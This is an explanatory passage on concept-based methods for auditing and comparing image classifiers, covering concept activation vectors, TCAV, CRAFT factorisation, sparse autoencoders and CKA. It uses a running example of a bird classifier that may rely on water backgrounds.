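# Concept-based methods for comparing and auditing neural networks on selected classes

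## What does it mean to explain a class prediction through concepts?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network responds to in terms a person would use for the same input, such as a colour, body part, texture or setting. Researchers build most of these explanations for image classifiers, which are programs that assign a photograph one label, or class, from a fixed list. An explanation might be that the label "coot" depends on the bird's white bill or on the open water around it, and anyone planning to use the classifier would want to know which.

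Suppose a conservation group has trained a classifier on photographs of two hundred bird species, including coots and moorhens. Both are stocky, dark water birds, but coots have white bills and moorhens have red bills with yellow tips. In the group's photographs, the coots nearly always float on open water and the moorhens mostly walk along grassy banks, so the classifier could separate the two species by the bill or by the background. The background would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not part of what the label means. Real classifiers also use shortcuts. If this one relied on the background, it would probably mistake a coot on a lawn for a moorhen.

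### From photograph to score

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers an inner layer computes for a given input are called its activations. Explanation methods usually split the network in two at one inner layer, often the last before the output. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, call the two parts the encoder and the head. The encoder turns the photograph into activations, and the head turns the activations into a decision about the class.

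In many image classifiers the head is a single linear layer, and its arithmetic is short enough to give in full. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, write the output for a class as a product of two lists of numbers plus a constant:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot a + b_c$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations for the photograph, $w_c$ is the list of weights learned for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a fixed offset. $z_c$ is the logit, the raw score for the class before a last step turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. Since the head receives only $a$, the water in the photograph can affect the coot logit only through $a$. This is why concept methods work on the activations rather than the pixels.

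### What accuracy and heatmaps leave out

Accuracy is the share of test photographs that a classifier labels correctly. If the test photographs come from the same lakes as the training photographs, a classifier that relies on water can be as accurate as one that relies on bills.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small standard network, on a large collection of bird photographs. For one copy, they pasted a small pink square onto 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a sea duck, so that the square predicted the class. For the other, they pasted it onto half the pictures of every class, so that it carried no information about the class. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. The researchers found a concept in the first network that responded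 to the pink square, and they could not reproduce it from the second network's activations, where the similarity score was near zero. Two other eider concepts, the bird's black-and-white pattern and a water background, appeared in both networks.

The researchers admit that networks this inaccurate yield rough concepts. One class among several hundred also could hardly have changed the overall accuracy, whatever happened within that class. But this is a general weakness of accuracy as a measure, and it applies equally to the coots.

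Kondapaneni and colleagues also found such differences without planting them, in two ready-made networks. ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, score 79.8% and 81.3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For the class "barbell", ResNet-50 had a concept that responded to hands lifting a barbell. When the researchers tried to predict that concept from the transformer's activations, the prediction was too high for weight plates and too low for pictures with people in them. They take this as a sign that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights. This interpretation is plausible, but it relies partly on people judging what the image patches in a collage have in common.

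The usual next step is a heatmap, which colours the regions of one photograph by how much each contributed to the prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists half a dozen classic ways of computing one. Suppose the heatmap for a coot is brightest along the bird's flank and the water beside it. The cause could be dark plumage, ripples, the reflection, or the colour blue. The viewer can see which regions mattered but has to guess which property of them did. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, criticise methods that score pixels for the same reason, and instead draw a separate map for each concept.

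A heatmap also covers only one photograph, so researchers call it a local explanation. Someone who wants to know how the network recognizes coots in general would have to look through hundreds of heatmaps and work out on their own what they have in common.

### Concepts as directions

To measure "open water" inside the classifier, we need to know how the activations represent it. If the layer has 512 numbers, each photograph is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most concept methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that adding water to a scene moves the point in roughly the same direction whatever else the scene contains. A vector in that direction is called the concept vector. The concept coefficient measures how strongly the activations indicate that the concept is present in one photograph. Some methods obtain the vectors from labelled examples, and others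 find them automatically.

The assumption buys a good deal. Suppose a handful of concept vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, with coefficients $u_1, \dots, u_k$, add up to something close to the activations. Putting that sum into the formula for the logit gives

$$z_c \approx u_1 (w_c \cdot v_1) + \dots + u_k (w_c \cdot v_k) + b_c$$

and each term is now one concept's contribution to the class. Say a photograph has a coefficient of 2 for "white bill" and 3 for "open water", and the head's weights for "coot" are worth 0.5 per unit of white bill and 1.5 per unit of water. The bill then adds 1 to the coot logit and the water adds 4.5, which is bad news for the conservation group. Real cases are messier. The concepts never rebuild the activations exactly, and with a more complicated head the sum does not split up like this, so a serious test alters the concept and runs the head again.

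The assumption that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is definite only once someone specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

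One of their examples shows how much the result depends on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a network on move records of the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations with a linear classifier. The classifier was 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the player's own stones from the opponent's. The activations did contain a good direction, but for a slightly different concept from the one people had first thought of. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

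For images there is now a direct test. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, took 46 vision encoders and a set of simple changes, such as dry to wet or two to three. They matched each picture from before the change with a close counterpart from after it, subtracted the activations, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way more often than differences between random pairs. Within one kind of image they nearly always did. Across kinds, the result depended heavily on the concept:

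| Change | Cases with a detectable direction within one kind of image | Cases where it carried over to another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Alignment can beat chance and still be weak. For dirty carpets in one group of models, the average alignment was 0.20, where 1 would mean perfectly parallel. Still, the pattern matters for anyone who studies a few classes closely. Photographs of coots on lakes resemble one another, so a water direction found among them is probably reliable for coots, but using it to measure water in pictures of herons among reeds would be much riskier.

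Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, call the assumption hard to verify and controversial. They drop it and let a concept be a curved surface in activation space, so the sum above no longer applies. Even when a concept has a clean direction, that proves only that the activations contain the concept. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that recognise individual animals, points out that reading a concept off the activations does not establish that the network uses it for its task.

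### One number for two models

Suppose the group acquires a second classifier and wants to know whether it works like the first. Comparing activations number by number won't work, because the seventeenth number in one network does not correspond to the seventeenth in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The group gives both networks the same hundred photographs, makes a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of photographs, and measures how well the two tables agree.

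In the common linear version, $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row per photograph and each column shifted to have a mean of zero, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a network's activations or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged. It does some things well. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match up corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, where earlier measures had failed.

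*How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which applies CKA to models of scientific papers, warns that a value of 0.9 does not mean 90% of anything is correct. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) goes further and says the values have no intuitive meaning.

The CKA score also does not reliably track how the networks behave. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that when two identical sets of activations are large, moving a single point far enough in one of them can bring linear CKA close to zero. They could also raise or lower the score almost at will with little change in the networks' outputs. Conversely, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which CKA still indicated high similarity between a network's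 original and altered activations after accuracy had dropped by over 15 percent.

Similarity scores can also mislead when the set of inputs is small. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that raw scores are above zero even for unrelated activations, and that the excess grows as the number of dimensions rises relative to the number of inputs. This would be a problem with, for example, two hundred photographs of coots and a layer of a thousand dimensions. The paper proposes shuffling the pairing between the two sets of activations to measure the score when there is no relationship, then calibrating the raw score against that baseline.

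Fixing all of this would still not make the score answer the group's question, because the score adds up every pair of photographs and every direction at once, and nobody can recover the parts from the total. Two classifiers that share a bill concept but differ over water could score the same as two that share a water concept but differ over bills. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to CKA and its relatives generally, since they measure how similar two representations are but do not identify the features they share.

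### Auditing one model, comparing several

The group has asked two separate questions. A concept audit can address whether the first classifier's coot predictions depend on open water, because it tests which concepts one model's predictions for stated classes depend on. The group would need a model comparison to find out whether the second classifier has a white-bill concept that the first lacks. A comparison tests which concepts two or more models share and which only one of them has.

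Audits and comparisons also need different evidence. An audit has to include the head, because a concept the head does not use has no effect on predictions. A comparison can examine only the encoders, but its result then concerns what the models represent. Both classifiers might represent water well while only one uses it to recognise coots. Audits also have more research behind them. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) criticise their field for putting nearly all its effort into building explanation methods and little into characterising models, and they call the work comparing models thin.

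Explaining a class prediction requires choosing which inputs the explanation covers. Canizales and colleagues call such a set a behaviour, and define it as a set of images on which some stated function has the same value. In practice, these are images the model treats alike. For example, all the truck images that a model misclassifies as cars form one behaviour, and all those it classifies correctly form another. Kondapaneni and colleagues instead use every image that the model assigns to a class, correctly or not, which also fits the definition.

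The choice between correctly labelled and misclassified images affects what an explanation can reveal. Among correctly labelled coots, white bills and open water nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which the model relied on. Moorhens misclassified as coots have red bills, so if most of them are on open water, the model may be relying on the water. However, a good classifier makes few such mistakes. The models that Canizales and colleagues studied were more than 85% accurate. A set of misclassified images typically held fewer than 100, while some sets of correctly labelled images were so large that the researchers cut them down to 700.

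## What has to be chosen before an audit starts?

The conservation group suspects that its classifier recognises coots by the open water around them. To test this, it must choose the exact question, the images, the layer of the network to examine, and the concepts. Each choice can change the answer, and the concepts are the hardest to choose.

### The question

The group can answer "Does the coot logit depend on open water?" by measuring that one concept, but "What does the coot logit depend on?" requires a method that finds candidate concepts by itself. The open question can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of, such as a photographer's watermark, while the narrow one gets a clearer answer. It makes sense to ask both, and to write down beforehand how large an effect would count as reliance on water.

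### Grouping images by label or by prediction

Suppose the group has 100 test photographs of coots and 100 of moorhens. The classifier recognises 92 of the coots and mistakes the other eight, mostly birds on lawns, for moorhens. It also mistakes five moorhens on a lake for coots. The group gets 100 photographs of coots if it selects images by their true label, but 97 if it selects those the classifier labels as coots, of which 92 show coots and five show moorhens.

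Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) selected images by label in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced concept activation vectors. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) selected them by the model's prediction in *CRAFT*, because they wanted to understand the model rather than how people had labelled the data. Kondapaneni and colleagues also selected images by prediction, for much the same reason.

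In an example from Fel and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. Their method attributed the mistake mainly to two concepts that often accompany shovels in the training photographs: dirt, and the ski pants people wear to clear snow. An audit that used only photographs labelled "shovel" would have missed this mistake.

But grouping by prediction leaves out the eight coots on lawns. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) suggests that such misses are informative. In one experiment, the researchers took waterbirds missed by a classifier biased towards sea backgrounds and moved their activations one small step along a gradient, a direction computed from how the model's output responds to changes. The coefficient for sea backgrounds rose systematically, while the one for bird features changed much less, as expected if the missed birds lacked a sea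 background.

It is probably safest to keep the recognised coots, the missed coots and the false coots as three separate sets, but the group may need to find more false coots because it has only five.

### The layer

Analyzing the last layer before the output keeps the arithmetic simple if the head is linear. But to separate the classes, a network has to bring photographs of the same class together by that layer, and Fel and colleagues argue that this blends distinct concepts. When a concept looks mixed, they take the 10% of image patches in which it is strongest and look for sub-concepts at an earlier layer. When asked whether a patch fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept, both experts and lay people chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

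According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the right layer depends heavily on the concept and the architecture, and shallower layers may represent some concepts better. Choosing the layer where a classifier detects the concept most accurately is also risky. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed a direction for "dog" at different layers of ResNet-50 and checked whether moving activations along it raised the scores of dog breeds more than those of other classes. At several late layers it did not clearly do so, even though concepts usually become easier to detect in later layers. Repeating the measurements at two or three layers would at least show whether an audit's conclusion depends on this choice.

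### Concepts from labelled examples

The oldest way to get a concept vector is to show the network examples. For open water, the procedure of Kim and colleagues works like this:

1. Collect photographs that contain open water, and a second set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the encoder and record the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It learns a list of weights $v$ and an offset $b$, and answers "water" whenever $v \cdot a + b > 0$.
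4. Keep $v$ as the concept vector.

The points where $v \cdot a + b = 0$ form a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the water side. Kim and colleagues call $v$ a concept activation vector, or CAV. The photographs don't have to come from the model's training data, and in some of their experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

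The second set of photographs matters as much as the first. If the group contrasts white bills with random photographs, the classifier may just learn to detect birds, whereas contrasting them with red bills makes it learn something closer to the colour. Kim and colleagues did this with textures, contrasting stripes with dots and meshes. They also warn that even a random set of images produces a vector, so getting a vector doesn't show that it represents a meaningful concept.

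When the activations have far more dimensions than there are example photographs, many boundaries separate the examples perfectly, each with its own normal. The resulting vector therefore depends partly on the algorithm that fits the classifier. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 concepts they tried were perfectly separable in the training images.

A simpler option is to average the activations of each set and subtract:

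$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average activation vector for images with the concept and $\mu^-$ the average for images without it. This has a unique answer and is less sensitive to noise. It also absorbs everything else that differs between the two sets. If 99 of the 100 water photographs contain a waterbird, the average will contain a good deal of waterbird, and the one empty lake will barely affect it.

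### When an accurate vector tracks the wrong thing

Researchers usually check a concept vector by testing whether its classifier detects the concept in new images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that this test proves little. They trained a classifier for each of 148 object concepts, such as cars, dogs and buildings, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. The classifiers averaged 81% accuracy on new images, where guessing would score 50%.

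Next they ran each classifier on more images without the object and collected its false alarms, such as pictures without a horse that the "horse" classifier had flagged as horses. For each object, they trained a second classifier to separate these false alarms from ordinary pictures without the object. These second classifiers were trained without any images of the object, yet they detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%.

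The vectors were also similar. The average cosine similarity between an ordinary vector and its false-alarm counterpart was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects found in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

This does not prove that the ordinary classifiers detected nothing but scenery. Some false alarms for "horse" may have been cows, which do look a bit like horses. So the researchers also pasted the objects onto random backgrounds and tested the classifiers again. They compared several ways of making a vector, including one that uses masks, which are outlines showing exactly where the object is:

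| How the vector was made | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence located on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Linear classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
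| Masks, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Pooling sums each feature over all positions in the image, so the vector cannot depend on where something appears. Without pooling, the vector for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because it was detecting sky.

Pasted pictures look odd, which may explain part of the drop, but 55% is still barely better than chance. The researchers recommend pooling, masks where they exist, more example images, and tests such as the random-background test instead of ordinary accuracy. They also tried subtracting the false-alarm direction from the ordinary vector, which removed much of the road and vegetation for "car". These remedies help, but the best result in the table is still only 60.7%.

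The conservation group's "open water" vector might partly represent "coot". An audit would then show that the coot logit depends on "water" even if the classifier ignored water. The group could reduce this risk by including lakes without coots among the water pictures and coots on lawns among the pictures without water. Text models have the same problem. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) starts from the observation that accuracy on held-out examples cannot show whether a language model's concept classifier depends on something other than its concept.

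### Concepts from text

Collecting examples for every concept is slow, but auditors can avoid it by using CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. The encoders are trained together so that an image and a fitting caption get similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. A phrase's embedding can therefore serve as a concept vector in CLIP's space. The auditor still has to connect that space to the classifier under audit.

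Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, do this with a single linear map. They put the phrase into a series of caption templates, such as "a photo of open water", run the captions through CLIP's text encoder, and average the results into one vector $t$. Then they run a large set of photographs through both the audited model and CLIP's image encoder, and fit a matrix $M$ and an offset $d$ that predict the CLIP embedding from the audited model's activations:

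$$\min_{M,\,d} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert M a_i + d - e_i \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of activations for photograph $i$, and $e_i$ is its CLIP embedding. The measure of open water in a new photograph with activations $a$ is the cosine similarity between $Ma + d$ and $t$.

This method is related to the others because $(Ma + d) \cdot t$ equals $a \cdot (M^\top t)$ plus a constant. Apart from the scaling in the cosine, the phrase therefore acts as the direction $M^\top t$ in the audited model's activations.

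CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of its space, so Canizales and colleagues subtract each kind's average before comparing them. They also fit a second map from CLIP back to the audited model, so that they can alter a concept and run the head on the result. Moayeri and colleagues found that moving the text vector into the model's space worked less well than moving the activations into CLIP's, possibly because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the spaces of most models they studied.

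After the one-off fit, each new concept requires only a phrase. Moayeri and colleagues ranked ImageNet classes by "red food" and found the American lobster near the top. Within that class, pictures of uncooked lobsters ranked lowest. On a dataset with labelled attributes, their scores ranked a random image with an attribute above a random image without it about 80% of the time. That is good for a method that needs no examples, but higher accuracy would be preferable for auditing one specific concept.

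Another, less visible weakness is that $M$ can learn to predict CLIP's embedding from any features that correlate with it. If most lakes in the fitting photographs have waterbirds on them, $M$ can use the waterbirds to predict the part of the embedding that represents water. Text removes the need for labelled examples, but the map can reintroduce the correlations that misled the labelled vectors.

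### Concepts found in the activations

Discovery methods start from the model's activations and look for patterns that recur. CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, begins with the photographs that the model assigns to a class. It cuts them into patches, enlarges each patch to the size of a normal input, and runs it through the encoder. Most current networks see cropped pictures during training, so patches are not too strange for them. The activations form a table $A$, with one row per patch, and CRAFT approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

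$$A \approx UW, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad W \ge 0$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept vector, and the rows together form the concept dictionary. Each row of $U$ holds one patch's concept coefficients. This technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, chooses $U$ and $W$ to minimise the squared error. Because neither matrix can contain negative numbers, a patch can only be a sum of concepts, not a difference such as "water minus bill". The activations must also be non-negative, which is true for layers that set negative values to zero.

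Take four patches, three activations and two concepts:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 & 3 \\ 2 & 6 & 3 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The first patch contains only the first concept, and the second patch contains only the second. The third patch is twice the first concept plus once the second: $2 \times (2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3)$. If the first patch shows only a lake and the second shows a bill, the group might call the concepts "open water" and "white bill". For a new photograph with activations $(6, 3, 4)$, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and finds the best-fitting non-negative coefficients, which are 3 for water and 1 for bill.

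If we remove the first two patches, both remaining patches contain water and a bill. The old concepts still fit perfectly, but so would the concepts $(4, 3, 3)$ and $(2, 6, 3)$, each of which is a mixture of water and bill. The error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. CRAFT cuts the photographs up because a small patch is more likely to contain only one thing. Without patches like that, the factorisation may never separate two concepts that always occur together.

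*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to cut up images. ACE, an earlier method, cut along the outlines of image regions and filled the surroundings with a flat colour, which added noise. CRAFT's square patches need no filling, but they still need enlarging and can cut through objects. Grobrügge and colleagues take precise outlines from a segmentation model and make the network ignore everything outside them.

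They also object that earlier researchers set the number of concepts arbitrarily, at 10 in one method and 25 in two others. In the example above, one concept could not have reproduced the first two patches, and a third would have added nothing. The right number is rarely this clear with real activations. Grobrügge and colleagues use the average number of segments per image, which is less arbitrary.

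A sparse autoencoder is another way to build a dictionary. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active concepts. In its simplest form it computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(aE + b), \qquad \hat a = uW$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $E$ and $b$ turn the activations into coefficients $u$, and $W$ is again the dictionary. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most coefficients at zero. CRAFT solves a small fitting problem for each new image, whereas the autoencoder gets the coefficients in one step. Researchers usually train autoencoders on far more data than a few classes provide, and one dictionary can then cover many classes.

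Sparse autoencoders can learn different dictionaries each time they are trained. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that they reconstructed activations better than older methods, but retraining one on the same data with a different random seed gave a stability score, based on cosine similarity, of around 0.5. The paper proposed a more constrained dictionary to fix this. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes that fix, attributing the apparent stability to how training starts and how the score works. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) goes back to solving for each input's coefficients separately and gets more consistent dictionaries across runs.

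The instability may matter less than it seems. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information relevant to predictions, while each of the others has little effect on its own. An auditor could therefore train several autoencoders and trust mainly the concepts that recur. The same precaution applies to CRAFT's factorisation, because its solver finds a good solution near its starting point, which may not be the best one.

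### Supplied or discovered?

If the group supplies the concepts, it knows what each is meant to represent, but it can only find what it thought to look for. A list of white bills, dark plumage, water and reeds would miss the photographer's watermark. Concept discovery can find shortcuts that nobody listed. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* factorised the activations of models with known biases and reliably recovered a concept dominated by the background. In related experiments, unbiased models produced no such concept. The datasets were chosen because they contained prominent shortcuts, so discovery could still miss a faint watermark.

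Discovered concepts have no names, so the auditor looks at the patches with the highest coefficients and guesses what they share. People are only moderately good at this. Fel and colleagues showed volunteers five patches from one class, four from the same concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Experts in machine learning succeeded 70% of the time and lay people 61%. Guessing would give 20%, so the concepts are far from arbitrary. But naming what the other four patches share is harder than finding the odd one out. An auditor could label patches of dark feathers against ripples as "plumage" or as "water", with opposite consequences for the coot classifier.

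Software can suggest names for concepts. Moayeri and colleagues used CLIP and a language model to translate vectors into captions, and people judged that the captions described the right class in over 92% of cases. Those vectors came from classifier heads, so each one stood for a class that already had a name, which makes them easier to caption than half-formed concepts from the middle of a network.

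As a compromise, Elisha and colleagues generate candidate attributes for each class as text, use a segmentation model to check which ones appear in the photographs, and keep those that occur often and cover enough of the object. They then build each concept vector from the difference of averages, using only the outlined regions. This removes much of the background that contaminated the vectors in *Probing the Probes*. However, the method is a poor choice for the coots, because its filter favours attributes that cover the bird and will tend to discard attributes of the lake.

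Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers tend to scrutinise discovered concepts, because they have to name them, but rarely question supplied ones, which already have names. It would be better to treat both kinds of name as guesses. The auditors could run discovery first, then collect labelled pictures of any concept that looks suspicious and test it directly.

### The probe set

Wherever the concepts come from, someone has to choose the images used to find or measure them, known as the probe set. Researchers have mostly used whichever datasets already had concept labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe set matters. They took one classifier of scenes, such as bedrooms and corn fields, and explained it twice using the same methods, once with each of two standard collections of labelled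 photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

The explanations were very different. With ADE20k, the class "hockey arena" depended on grandstands, goals and ice rinks, while with Pascal it depended on playthings and roads. The researchers also labelled 123 individual neurons with each collection, and 60 got very different labels. One was labelled a pool-table neuron with ADE20k and a horse neuron with Pascal. For 32 concepts, they trained concept activation vectors on both collections. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, which means they were nearly perpendicular on average.

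One likely reason is that the collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and "dog" came out as important for corn fields when Pascal was used. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the model's training data.

This advice is in tension with the lesson of *Probing the Probes*. A probe set just like the group's training photographs would show coots on water and moorhens on grass, so the water vector learned from it would partly encode coots. The group needs photographs that resemble the training set in lighting and distance but show the concepts in unusual combinations, such as coots on lawns. It will probably have to take these itself, because existing datasets are unlikely to contain them.

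The second finding of Ramaswamy and colleagues is that concepts are usually harder to detect than the classes they are used to explain. This is surprising, because if a model uses showers to recognise bathrooms, one would expect showers to be easier to detect. They scored detection by average precision, adjusted for rarity, where 100% is perfect. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a standard collection and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. For a standard bird dataset, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. One explanation of "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom itself.

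Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which seems too strict. A classifier can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer. Their comparison was also somewhat uneven, because a whole network had been trained on the classes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on existing activations. But an explanation that relies heavily on a concept the model can barely detect deserves suspicion.

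Finally, people have to be able to use the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts were present in photographs and then guess which of four classes the model had predicted. With 8 concepts, participants found 72% of those present and took 17 seconds per image. With 32, they found 57% and took 46 seconds. They guessed the prediction correctly 65% of the time with 8 concepts and 64% with 32, hardly better than the 60% accuracy of people who saw only example images. When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

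The researchers recommend showing readers at most 32 concepts. The participants had little background in machine learning, and an engineer debugging a model might tolerate more. But recognition had already dropped to 61% with 16 concepts, so a shorter list is better if it covers the question. The search itself can include more concepts than the reader sees. Canizales and colleagues search vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts for explanations that contain only a few.

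## How is a prediction shown to depend on a concept?

Suppose the conservation group has found a vector for open water that it trusts. The head might still not use water, so the group has to change how strongly the activations represent it and measure the effect on the coot logit. It can move the activations slightly towards water, add up the effect as the water signal increases from zero, or erase the signal and check whether the classifier still predicts "coot". Erasure gives the strongest evidence but is the hardest to do cleanly.

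### Nudging the activations towards a concept

Kim and colleagues designed concept activation vectors for a test they call TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. For a photograph with activations $a$, they compute how fast the logit of class $c$ rises as the activations move along the concept vector $v$:

$$S(a) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z_c(a + \epsilon v) - z_c(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla z_c(a) \cdot v$$

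The gradient $\nabla z_c(a)$ lists how fast the logit rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs, $X_c$, for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S(a(x)) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

A score of 1 means a nudge towards water raises the coot logit in every coot photograph, and 0 means it never does. A score near 0.5 means the nudge has no consistent effect.

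A small example has four coot photographs and a layer with only two activations. Training a water vector gives (0.6, 0.8). Repeating the training with a different batch of random photographs as the contrast gives (0.8, 0.6). The two vectors are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

| Photograph | Gradient of the coot logit | Sensitivity, first vector | Sensitivity, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
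| A | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | (−2, −1) | −2.0 | −2.2 |

With the first vector, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. With the second, the score drops to 0.5 because photograph C's sensitivity falls from just above zero to just below it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that scores in real audits can also shift like this, from 0.7 in one run to 0.5 in the next.

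Kim and colleagues guard against such accidents by training the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photographs. They run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores and keep the concept only if the average differs significantly from 0.5. At one layer of GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, this test eliminated the concept "dotted" despite its high score for the class "zebra".

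The test is fairly easy to pass. A concept that scores 0.53 in every run will pass, although its effect is hardly consistent across the class. A meaningless concept, such as a random batch of photographs, might also pass, because the batch stays the same in all 500 runs, so the vectors resemble one another and can give similar scores every time. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) instead required a concept's scores to differ from those of random vectors, which seems safer.

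At the layer that feeds a linear head, the gradient of the coot logit is the same list of weights for every photograph. Every photograph therefore has the same sensitivity to a given concept vector, and the TCAV score for a single vector can only be 0 or 1. Sensitivity can differ between photographs only at earlier layers, where the rest of the network is not linear.

Kim and colleagues got sensible results with TCAV on two widely used networks. "Red" mattered for fire engines and "arms" for dumbbells, and "female" was highly relevant to aprons. They also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have learned to use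 the picture, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely tracked this accuracy. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

### Making the score steadier

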